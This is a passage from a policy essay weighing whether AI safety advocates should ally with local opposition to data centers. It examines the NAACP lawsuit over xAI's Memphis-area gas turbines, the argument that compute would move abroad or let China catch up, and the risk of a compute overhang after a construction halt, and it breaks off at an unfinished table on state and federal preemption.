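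The NAACP sued on April 14 and asked for an emergency injunction on May 6. On June 15 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* (2026), the department argued that the executive branch controls enforcement of the law, and that turning off the turbines would harm national security because the Pentagon relies on xAI's model, Grok. The head of the EPA joined the request in July, according to Kanu and Wittenberg's *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (2026), although his agency's policy still supported the NAACP on whether turbines need permits.

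Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the lawsuit but could not end it (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department responded with a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it can end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On October 30 Brown also denied xAI's own request for dismissal, holding that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind her (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

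The residents had therefore won the main legal argument, but Brown had not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or what it should pay, and there was no sign of an order to stop the turbines. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting from the arrival of the first Southaven turbines until Brown's October 30 ruling would cost at most about $57 million, or 0.16% of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 had cost by August. A company in a hurry would willingly pay that, so only an order to stop the turbines would be a serious threat.

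### What is known about the health risk

Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form ozone and fine particles, which make asthma and other lung diseases worse. The air around Memphis was bad before xAI arrived. In 2024 the American Lung Association gave an F for ozone to Shelby County and to DeSoto County, where Southaven is. *'How come I can't breathe?'* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that South Memphis already had the most emergency department visits for asthma in Tennessee. The nearest homes are half a mile from the Southaven plant, and nine schools are within three miles.

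That is enough to justify the complaint, but the evidence has limits. The 1,700 tons is an estimate of what the turbines could emit in a year, not a measurement. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, the plaintiffs now allege more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The NAACP members in the complaint describe worrying, hearing noise and avoiding their own gardens, and one wears earplugs at night. None says the turbines gave her a disease, and nobody has established how many people the pollution has made ill.

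Each side has also disputed the other's air data. The City of Memphis had the air tested on two days in June 2025 and said none of the pollutants it checked was at a dangerous level. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected that the city hadn't tested for ozone, the area's most troublesome pollutant. Two days of readings are also weak evidence about a year of emissions. Mississippi later relied largely on xAI's own modeling when it approved the 41 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) says this modeling minimized or ignored pollution from the plant and other sources nearby.

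The law center represents one side, so its criticisms need checking too. But a safety group wouldn't have to rely on any disputed number. It could say without exaggerating that xAI ran dozens of large turbines without air permits, near homes and schools, in a place with a serious ozone problem. Much of what people tell planning boards about data centers is easier to challenge as exaggerated.

### Cleaner power would help xAI train its models

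The plaintiffs are asking the court to stop xAI from running the turbines until it has permits, make it install the best available pollution controls, and fine it. Those controls could cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 90% or more at the turbines that lack them, which included 13 of the first 27.

The 41-turbine plant that Mississippi approved could generate 1,200 megawatts, about two and a half times as much as the 27 turbines, while its permit allows about a quarter of the nitrogen oxides those turbines could emit. Residents still object to the plant, and the law center has appealed the permit. But if xAI replaced all its temporary turbines with ones that had proper pollution controls, the neighbors would breathe much cleaner air and xAI would have more power for training. A safety advocate who joined the campaign to delay training would then have gained less from it.

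Some local people want more than cleaner power. One petition, *Stop Construction and Operations of Colossus and Colossus 2 xAI Facilities*, calls for closing both data centers. In May 2025 the NAACP asked local officials to halt operations at the first one (*NAACP calls on Memphis officials to halt operations*). But the president of its DeSoto County branch told Earthjustice, which also represents the NAACP, that he wanted "strict guidelines" and proof that xAI was following them (*The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution*). A safety group that wants Colossus closed could find people in Memphis who agree, but it couldn't assume they would reject a settlement that kept Colossus open.

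The dispute hasn't visibly slowed the growth of xAI's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 278,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, and that this number doubled by early April 2026 and doubled again by mid-June. The second doubling came in the ten weeks around the filing of the lawsuit. It might have happened faster without the legal trouble, but there is no sign of that.

Even closing Colossus 2 permanently would delay the industry by only nine or ten days, according to the formula used earlier. This assumes that the world's AI compute has tripled annually since the end of 2025, which would mean the site had just under 3% of it in August. An injunction would probably cause a shorter delay, because xAI could switch the turbines back on once it had permits and controls.

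A better opportunity came at the start. If Shelby County had insisted on a permit before any turbine ran, xAI would have had to wait or begin with less power. Instead the permit came about eleven months after the first 16 turbines. Over roughly that period, Colossus 1 grew from about 25,000 H100-equivalents to 276,000. Enforcing the law on time would have protected the neighbors and might have slowed a frontier developer, without anyone having to agree about superintelligence. But the public had only a few months to act between the announcement and the first big cluster of chips.

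### A safety-focused company moved in

xAI is an easy target for safety advocates. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized it for not publishing its safety testing. Some Memphis residents were upset by antisemitic and racist posts from Grok, as ProPublica reported, so worries about the model itself were already part of the local argument.

But the first data center now serves Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about AI risk. Anthropic announced the deal on May 6, 2026, the day the NAACP asked for its injunction. Since June, Anthropic has also shared Colossus 2, the data center that the disputed turbines supply, with xAI and the coding company Cursor.

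Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that the first site would provide more capacity for its paying subscribers. It also repeated a promise to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices caused by its American data centers. That promise addresses a common complaint about data centers, but the announcement did not mention the turbines or air pollution, which people in Memphis and Southaven have been complaining about for two years.

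This makes the campaign much more awkward for safety advocates who joined because xAI seemed reckless, since they would now be trying to restrict the power supply of a developer that many people in AI safety prefer. Advocates who want every frontier developer to stop don't have this problem. A group should know whether it objects to xAI in particular or to all frontier development before it joins the campaign.

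### What an AI safety group could have offered

There is no public sign that any AI safety group took part in the Memphis or Southaven campaigns. According to the NAACP's complaint, the NAACP, Young, Gifted & Green, Memphis Community Against Pollution and Protect Our Aquifer held and attended public meetings and wrote hundreds of letters and comments. Students organized as Tigers Against Pollution. *Protesters block entrance to xAI's Memphis data center* (LaGrone, 2026) describes the people who blocked the entrance to Colossus 1 on May 1, 2026, as environmental activists objecting to the turbines. Residents' groups therefore seem to have received no offer from safety advocates, and nobody knows how they would have responded to one.

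The residents had already done the hardest work without AI safety advocates, and a few volunteers concerned about superintelligence would not have added much. The residents had two experienced legal organizations, a national civil rights group with more than 2,500 members in Shelby County, and aerial photographs clear enough to count the turbines.

A safety group could have been more useful in two ways. First, it could have warned residents early. If someone who tracks frontier data centers had told them in June 2024 that the site would need far more power than its grid connection could provide, residents might have started asking about generators before any were installed.

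The second was pressure on Anthropic. The employees whom Stop the AI Race had tried to reach with its San Francisco protest would be an excellent audience for the Memphis complaint. A safety group could have asked Anthropic to rent the data centers only if xAI got permits and installed controls. xAI has ignored its neighbors with little difficulty, but a large customer would be harder to ignore. This request wouldn't slow training either. It would get residents something they need from people they can't easily reach, which is a much better way to begin an alliance than asking residents to care about extinction.

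In return, residents might have listened to safety advocates. Adams called the way Colossus arrived a "robbery of democracy" and asked who truly runs the city. A safety advocate could agree with that criticism and then explain why the same question applies to the models being trained inside Colossus. Some residents would probably have been interested, but we can only guess whether they would have gone on to support an AI law.

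The alliance could also have seriously damaged the residents' lawsuit, which depends on showing that the pollution harms them. Brown rejected xAI's constitutional objection partly because people who bring such suits seek penalties that "redress harm to themselves." The risk of human extinction is irrelevant to a Clean Air Act case, and an ally who kept raising it would help xAI portray the lawsuit as an attack on AI. The Justice Department was already telling the court that national security depended on keeping Grok running.

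A settlement offer would cause the most trouble between residents and a safety group. Suppose xAI agreed to install full pollution controls within a few months if the NAACP dropped the case. Most neighbors would have good reason to accept, but a safety group that wanted Colossus closed would have good reason to hold out. Each extra month could add about 140 tons of nitrogen oxides, by the NAACP's estimate for the first 27 turbines alone. People in Southaven and South Memphis would breathe that pollution, but hardly any of the safety group's members would. The residents should decide whether to settle, and a safety group that couldn't accept their decision should stay out of the campaign.

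## Checking whether the computing moves to China or elsewhere

People who object to slowing data centers often say that China will take the lead in AI if America slows down. This objection depends on four linked claims: American construction slows, American AI companies end up with less compute, Chinese companies gain on them, and a Chinese lead makes AI more dangerous. An advocate can accept some of these claims and reject others.

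*New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America*, from the free-market think tank R Street, raises the objection to New York's order. It quotes Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, who responded to the order with "China wins." Some safety advocates share the worry. If someone is going to build powerful AI, these advocates would rather it be a company with safety researchers in a country with a free press.

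Fetterman's remark doesn't apply to New York's order. By the earlier estimate, the order probably delays AI by between a day and a week, while the best Chinese models are months behind. Almost any single refusal is also too small to matter. The objection is much more serious against a national halt, or against so many local halts that developers run out of American sites.

### When American companies build abroad

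Even then, American companies would not necessarily lose the compute, because they could build in other countries. People often confuse this with Chinese companies catching up. At OpenAI's planned one-gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates, for example, an American company would still be using the chips. Building there would disappoint someone who hoped to delay OpenAI, but it wouldn't put China ahead.

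OpenAI announced the project in 2025, before most of the American moratoria. The project shows that a leading developer is willing to build abroad, but not that local opposition led it to do so.

The best estimate of how easily projects could leave comes from *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The paper models the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over twelve years. In the United States, the data center would be worth about $10 billion, and each year of delay would reduce that by about $550 million. The table compares delay with other setbacks.

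| Change to a 100-megawatt American data center | Lost value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |

If the cost of delay is proportional to size, a campus like the one in Saline Township would lose about $15 million a day. The developer there agreed to pay the area $14 million in total, so the payment would have been worth making if it prevented even one day of delay.

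In the model, the United States ranks second of the ten countries, behind the UAE. If the typical American project took a year longer, the country would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. There are several reasons to be careful about treating this as strong evidence that delays drive projects abroad.

A moratorium in one county doesn't add a year to the typical American project, because the developer can usually try another county. The differences between countries are also small. The UAE's advantage over the United States is about 3.5%, while a 5% increase in revenue would raise a data center's value by about 8.5%. A company with enough customers might build in both countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues start counting after the developer has obtained land and initial planning permission, but many local campaigns block projects while the developer is still trying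 to get them.

The UAE may also be less attractive than its ranking suggests, because the main estimate leaves out the recent war with Iran. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Iran's military has also publicly threatened OpenAI's site. In the paper's scenario for a long war, the UAE drops to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.

The Gulf couldn't replace America's whole buildout. Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. A one-gigawatt data center running all year uses almost 9 terawatt-hours, so the Gulf has room for several giant campuses. But the 60 gigawatts of American data centers that the earlier example assumed in two years' time would use about two thirds of the Gulf's electricity.

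Safety advocates would still lose something if a project went abroad, because a government can inspect and regulate the data centers on its own soil. Gulf governments can also override local opposition. A group that drove a frontier campus from Michigan to the UAE would move it from a place where residents at least got a vote and a court case to one where they would get neither. A move to Finland or Canada would be less worrying. The US government would keep some control in all of these places because it can attach conditions to exports of American chips.

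### How much compute China has

In 2025, about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States and 14% were in China, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

China makes very few advanced chips of its own. Huawei, its leading AI chip company, will probably produce only 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, according to an estimate that the Hudson Institute cites. Chinese companies therefore depend heavily on American chips, including many that the US government has tried to keep from them. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost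 half of China's AI compute.

Nobody has an exact count of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Renting chips outside China was easier than smuggling them and generally legal. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

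China lacks chips, but it already has more than enough land and electricity for the ones it can make. Refusing a data center permit in Ohio doesn't give it any more chips. A halt to data center construction in the US could help China directly mainly through Nvidia, which would have unsold chips and a strong reason to lobby for selling them elsewhere. Whether those chips reached Chinese companies would depend on export controls.

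Those controls became much stricter in November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the restrictions by renting chips abroad. Data centers abroad now need a license if they use advanced American chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. Jeong (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that the threshold is the compute of about 750 H100s, and that existing providers have until February 2027 to get a license or stop.

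The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had expected China's AI compute to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027. China would have rented 2.8 million of those 8.8 million abroad, so the rule could cut the 2027 total by almost a third.

Chip policy can change America's compute lead over China far more than any county board can. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, estimates that strict enforcement of chip controls would give America 12 times as much compute as China in 2027, rather than 6 times. If campaigners permanently removed a tenth of American compute, a sixfold lead would shrink only to 5.4 times.

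Looser export controls could greatly increase China's computing power. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* warned that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Washington allowed sales, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 chips had arrived by November.

### How close the models are

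China is much closer to the United States in the quality of its models than in compute. In June 2026, its best models trailed America's by 6%, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%. It was published by China Daily, a state newspaper, but both sources show the gap narrowing.

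Test percentages don't convert neatly into time. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's lag at "several months or more". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a lag of three to six months stretching to nine under the new restrictions. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end.

There are early signs that the chip restrictions are hurting Chinese AI companies. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Jeong reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it can't rent chips abroad. Companies short of chips may exaggerate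 the problem or blame it for other failures, but Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, relays a separate forecast that the gap could widen through 2027.

If American companies stopped adding compute when they had six times as much as China, and China's compute kept growing at the rate the Institute for Progress projected before the new rule, China would catch up in about two years and nine months. If American companies had twelve times as much, catching up would take nearly four years. They could keep training models in their existing data centers in the meantime.

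Chinese models could catch up sooner than that, since they have come close with far less compute. But Parekh notes that their developers did this partly by training on the outputs of America's best models. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. China would probably gain on America during a long national halt, but by less than the objection implies, and China's own progress might be slower than it is today.

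### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

The last step in the argument is the hardest to test. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, as the Soviet Union did before Chernobyl, and that this makes an AI catastrophe more likely. They quote Yoshua Bengio, who has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, making much the same point. The argument is reasonable, and anyone who fears that a dictatorship would use AI to entrench itself has another reason to want America ahead.

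The objection that computing would move abroad has less force for people who expect superintelligence to escape anyone's control. MIRI's leaders think it would kill everyone no matter who built it. If they are right, the timing of the first one matters, not who builds it. Suppose America stopped improving its models and China carried on at its current pace, nine months behind. The dangerous model would then arrive nine months late. Someone who fears extinction would welcome that delay, which is far longer than any local campaign is likely to win, but someone who fears Chinese dominance would object that America had lost the race. Safety advocates who agree on all the estimates can therefore still disagree about a halt.

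A common reply to the objection is that racing is itself the danger, because companies afraid of losing skip safety work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that a tighter race puts more pressure on democracies to cut corners. But they conclude that America and its allies need a clear lead, which would give them time to be careful. By that reasoning, a halt that let China close the gap could make American companies more reckless once they started building again.

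The strongest reply to the objection is that America could slow both countries by combining a halt with export controls. Some of the people who worry most about China accept part of this. Rhodium Group describes the view of Anthropic and many China hawks that the United States can pace its own AI development only if it also slows China's. Even Masley, who doubts that the backlash helps, makes an exception for this combination. But tighter controls also give China more reason to make its own chips. With strict enforcement, Rhodium Group expects America to have a 5- to 17-fold lead in 2030, depending mostly on how well China succeeds at this.

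People who want a treaty say that someone has to stop first. So far, a few heads of AI companies have said they would support slowing down, but only if others did too. The findings in Sanders's bill, for example, quote Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down. A halt in the United States would be much more convincing than another conditional statement. But it would also give up something America could have traded for a Chinese halt. A temporary halt that Congress could lift if China refused to negotiate would partly avoid that problem, though China might wait for it to end.

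### Would the Moratorium Act's chip rule work?

Sanders's bill tries to answer the race objection by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Under the Senate text, the ban would start the day the bill became law. At that point, the United States would not have passed the laws the bill demands, and probably no other country would have either. So companies could not take new American chips to the UAE, Finland or Canada, and Nvidia could not legally sell its unsold chips to Chinese AI companies.

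In theory, that answers both versions of the objection. It is stricter than the current rules, which allow some H200 sales to China and leave most allies free to buy. It would also reward countries that copied America's laws, because they could buy chips again.

But the bill has gaps. Its export section covers shipments of hardware but doesn't mention renting, so the bill would rely on the November rule to stop Chinese companies from using chips already abroad. The bill also provides no money for catching smugglers. Jeong reports that the Commerce Department had only eight export control officers overseas in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026. The ban could also anger the Netherlands and Japan, allies whose help America would need because they make much of the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment.

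The bill would therefore deal with American companies moving abroad better than with China. It would probably still leave China further behind than a halt with no export ban would. But Congress might pass the halt and drop or weaken the export ban under pressure from chip companies and allies. A safety group that supports the bill because of the export ban should be ready to withdraw its support if that happens.

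### What should change your mind

The race objection would become much stronger if a Chinese company trained a leading model on Chinese chips, or if Huawei's production rose from 1 or 2% of America's to about 20%. It would also become stronger if the US government started approving sales of millions of H200s, or if developers who lost American sites began sending their chips to buyers with ties to China. Any of these changes would make a national halt riskier, though a single county's refusal would still hardly matter.

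The concern about falling behind China would weaken if Chinese developers such as Tencent kept missing their schedules and the gap between American and Chinese models grew beyond nine months. The February licensing deadline is an early test. If Chinese companies lose their rented chips and can't replace them, America could slow down for longer without falling behind. A credible sign that Beijing would accept limits on its own AI companies would matter even more.

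The main sign of whether computing is moving abroad is where American companies put their next large campuses. If many of them lose sites at home, build in Canada, Finland or the Gulf instead, and have those campuses running about as soon as the American ones would have been, the campaigns are causing little delay and making the sites harder to regulate. If the companies wait for American permits, the campaigns are causing some delay.

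## Checking what happens when a delay ends

If American companies have to wait for permits, they may build data centers much faster once the wait ends than they did before. People who study AI risk call the unused capacity that builds up in the meantime a compute overhang. They worry that AI would advance suddenly when the restriction lifts, and that this would be more dangerous than the steady progress it replaced.

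A single county's refusal can't cause this, because it delays the industry by days at most. The worry applies to a national halt, or to enough state halts to have the same effect.

### From idle hardware to idle permits

The idea comes from work that wasn't about pauses. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, considered what would happen if computers became powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone knew how to program it. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarizes the argument. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing its makers can afford, so they won't be able to run many more copies. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers work on the problem. When they succeed, they can run a huge number of copies at once, and progress could become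 explosive.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term this way, for hardware that people could switch to running powerful AI as soon as the software existed. Later writers applied it to regulation. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as how much the leading companies could quickly improve their models if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a version of this argument to explain why he didn't sign the 2023 pause letter. He asked his biographer to imagine a ten-year moratorium on AI, during which engineers kept improving chips and data centers. When the moratorium ended, a talented programmer in his parents' garage would own a home computer as powerful as a data center. Hassabis thought the race would then be far worse than today's, which at least has only a few leading developers who know each other.

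Hassabis's example stops the AI work and lets the hardware continue, while a halt to data center construction does roughly the reverse. People on both sides of the debate often argue about a construction halt as if he had described one.

Some people who worried about overhang suggested slowing hardware progress as a remedy. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, the long trend toward cheaper and denser chips, although he doubted anyone would want to. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that cheap hardware could let small teams build superintelligence, and says slower hardware progress might help. A construction halt would only partly achieve this, because it limits how many chips companies can run but not how good the chips become.

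### What builds up during a construction halt

Algorithms would keep improving during a halt, but companies could use most of the improvements immediately in their existing data centers. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, cites an estimate in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, after a year without new hardware, companies could get results from their existing hardware that would have taken 2.8 times as much compute at the start. Carlsmith expects slower progress in a pause, partly because researchers would have less compute for experiments. In either case, most of the gains would come during the halt and add little to the jump afterward, except for any from methods that only work at a larger scale.

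Chips are different. Under an ordinary moratorium, a company could replace its old chips with better ones, which would relieve some of the pent-up demand for compute. Sanders's bill would forbid that. Companies could still buy chips and store them, but a stored chip earns nothing and loses value whenever a better one comes out. Better chip designs would not lose value during the halt, though, so each megawatt built afterward would provide more compute than one built before.

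Transformers, gas turbines and power contracts stay useful much longer than chips. A company that expected a short halt could use the time to secure grid connections and build power plants, then put up data centers beside them when the halt ended. It could also save the money it would have spent building data centers, unless its investors wanted it back.

### A one-year freeze in numbers

Suppose computing capacity normally triples every year, and a national halt freezes it for one year. If today's capacity is 1, it would reach 3 after one year and 9 after two without the halt. With the halt, it is still 1 after one year. If companies have stockpiled enough to grow ninefold in the following year, they reach 9 by the end of it, the same level as without the halt.

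The halt then causes no lasting delay in capacity, but society faces a ninefold jump in one year instead of a threefold one. If algorithms also kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, the value of that compute would rise about 25-fold in the catch-up year, rather than the usual 8.5-fold or so.

The general formula is simple. Let capacity normally grow G-fold a year, let the halt last h years, and let capacity grow r-fold a year afterward. It regains its old path after t years, when r^t = G^(h + t). Solving for t gives:

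t = h × ln G / (ln r − ln G)

The equation has a solution only if r is greater than G, so a company that returns to its normal growth rate never catches up. The table assumes a one-year halt and a normal growth factor of three.

| Yearly growth after the halt | Delay left one year after it ends | Time to regain the old path |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 16 months and growing | Never |
| Threefold | 12 months | Never |
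| Fourfold | 9 months | 3 years 10 months |
| Sixfold | 4 months | 1 year 7 months |
| Ninefold | None | 1 year |

Longer halts are harder to make up. After a two-year halt, companies would need 27-fold growth to recover within a year.

Capacity does not get ahead of where it would have been in any of these cases, so a model that needs nine times today's compute would not arrive any sooner because of the halt. But people would have less time to prepare as capacity approached that level. Without the halt, the industry takes a year to go from 1 to 3 times today's capacity and another year to go from 3 to 9. With the halt and ninefold growth, it spends a year at 1, then takes only six months for each step. Safety researchers get an extra year with models trained on today's capacity and lose six months at each of the next two stages.

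That could be a bad trade. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that time is more valuable near the end, when researchers can study stronger models and know better what the dangerous ones will look like. But even if capacity fully recovers, companies still lose the work they would have done with it in the meantime. Over the two years in the example, they would have about 36% less computing, so they would do fewer experiments and training runs.

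### Could companies build two years' worth in one?

In the example, the industry would normally add 2 units of capacity in the first year and 6 in the second. If a halt takes up the first year, the industry has to add all 8 in the second to grow ninefold. So suppliers must keep expanding during the halt, when nobody can install their products, and someone must pay to store the 2 units made during it.

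Now suppose suppliers don't expand, and keep producing two thirds of a unit a year, as they did in the year before the halt. If they sell the halted year's output to other customers, AI companies can add only two thirds of a unit in the first year back and end that year about 18 months behind their old path. If suppliers instead store all of that output and AI companies install it too, the companies are still about 15 months behind. A one-year halt could therefore set the AI industry back by more than a year.

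Shortages make that more plausible. In January 2026 Hassabis said that a lack of critical components, such as the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, was limiting how fast AI could scale (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Competing companies restarting construction would all need that memory in the same month, along with electrical transformers and factory time for packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory. But a halt would also give suppliers time to work through their backlogs, so a shortage today doesn't prove there would be one when the halt ended.

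Individual companies can grow that fast. xAI's first Colossus data center grew about elevenfold in roughly eleven months. But xAI was buying a small share of the world's chips and could outbid other companies for them, which the industry as a whole can't do.

AI companies that ran short of compute have mostly rationed it, as Anthropic did with its daytime training breaks, or found more elsewhere, as Chinese developers did by renting abroad. None of these companies suddenly got back all the compute it had missed, so we can learn little from them about a rebound.

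Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, but Asterisk reports that the regional buildout continued, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon committing billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This pause isn't a better test, because companies that can build in a neighboring country don't need to stockpile resources for when a halt ends. An overhang is therefore most likely after a halt that companies couldn't escape by moving, which is the kind safety advocates would consider successful.

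### Technologies that stopped and started again

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress. The researcher found no good examples of steady progress that paused because of an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and then rapidly caught up to the old trend.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a record-breaking car, speeds rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend.

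Jet engines improved during those years because air forces and airlines wanted better ones, and record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market. AI, by contrast, is one of the largest markets for the chips it uses. If AI companies stopped installing chips for a year, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to improve them. This seriously weakens the assumption that hardware would keep improving at its normal pace during a halt.

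The study gives two other reasons why rebounds are rare. Investors and skilled workers leave an industry when the government stops it, and some don't return. Temporary bans also tend to turn into permanent rules. In 1974 American scientists temporarily stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A year later they replaced the ban with strict guidelines.

That last reason is weaker for data centers. Most local moratoria lapse unless officials vote to extend them. They also end at different times, which would spread out any rush to build, whereas a national halt could end everywhere on the same day.

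In the forum discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a commenter proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. The treaties limited the construction of large warships while aircraft kept improving. By the commenter's count, American aircraft carrier strength then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. The study's author found the available figures for navy size too unreliable to use, with errors of up to a factor of ten. Another participant pointed out that America built so many carriers because it was at war. Even if the eightfold figure is right, it means growth of about 70% a year over four years, well below the rate AI companies already consider normal.

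The lack of examples doesn't prove that AI would behave the same way, because few important technologies have stopped abruptly and then been free to resume. Another commenter thought deep learning was an example, since researchers have often beaten records by running existing methods on better hardware. The study still calls overhang "bad and plausible", and argues only against treating it as the most likely result of a pause.

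### Using the time and slowing the restart

A safety advocate can accept that some catch-up would happen and still want the delay. But anyone who supports a moratorium needs an answer to Nat Purser's question in Asterisk: "what do you plan to do with the time you've bought?"

Carlsmith thinks research on controlling AI is the best use of a delay. He also mentions preparing society and strengthening the restrictions. But human researchers are scarce and slow, so he puts a lot of hope in AI systems that could do safety research, and those systems need compute. A construction halt would leave less compute for safety research unless companies diverted some from other uses.

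A pause on training is better in this respect because companies' compute keeps growing during the delay, whereas a construction halt provides the extra time without the extra compute. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company whose compute quadruples every year. If the company starts its development program a year late, it can match the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In one version, a company that does safety research first and then repeats its original program cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Those figures come from assumptions, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk. But the model shows that an overhang can be useful if a rule controls how companies use it.

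Halting training and halting data center construction might work best together. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two rival countries that both pause training while their compute keeps growing. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months, so the leader would have much less time to respond to cheating. That time shrinks because compute grows, and limiting construction would slow or stop the growth. PauseAI and MIRI, which want a treaty on training, therefore have a reason to want the treaty to limit construction too.

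Governments could also control how quickly growth resumes. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests raising the ceiling gradually instead of removing it all at once. In the worked example, a rule limiting growth to threefold a year would make the one-year delay permanent and prevent the jump. The rule would have to limit compute rather than power, because better chips would let companies get more compute from each megawatt. Carlsmith similarly wants developers to meet a safety standard at each new stage, and warns against imagining a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged.

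Sanders's bill has no such limit on the pace of construction after the halt. Its requirement that communities be able to reject data centers would slow the restart somewhat, but only as much as those communities chose. A planned restart also works only if the halt ends as planned. A court could strike the law down, or Congress could repeal it in a panic about China. If the limit on construction were in the same law, it would probably disappear too, which is a good reason to pass it separately.

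### What each side has to show

Someone who opposes a halt because of overhang should be able to say what companies would stockpile, who would pay for it, and how suppliers could exceed the industry's usual growth once the halt ends. Saying that chips will improve isn't enough. The opponent also has to argue that the lost time with stronger models would be worth more than the extra time before they arrive.

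Someone who supports a halt should be able to name the safety work or legislation they expect during it, and explain who would control the pace of building afterward. A supporter who can do neither is relying on companies being unable to catch up once the halt ends. A shortage of memory chips may well keep them from catching up, but a safety plan shouldn't depend on that.

If a national halt began, companies' spending would soon show what they expected to happen when it ended. Canceled chip orders and abandoned power contracts would point to a slow restart. If companies kept paying for electricity at empty sites and reserving memory for data centers they weren't allowed to build, they would be preparing to catch up. The government would then need restart rules in place before the halt ended.

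## Checking whether a local win survives federal and state override

A court or a higher level of government can overrule a county that refuses a data center. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher level of government overrides the powers of a lower one. A governor who ordered a halt can also quietly drop it. No federal law yet forces an unwilling town to accept a data center, but developers and the White House both want to make refusals harder.

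### Who can say no

A large data center usually needs approval from several bodies, and one refusal can be enough to stop it.

| Body | What it controls | How it can stop a project |
|---|---|---|
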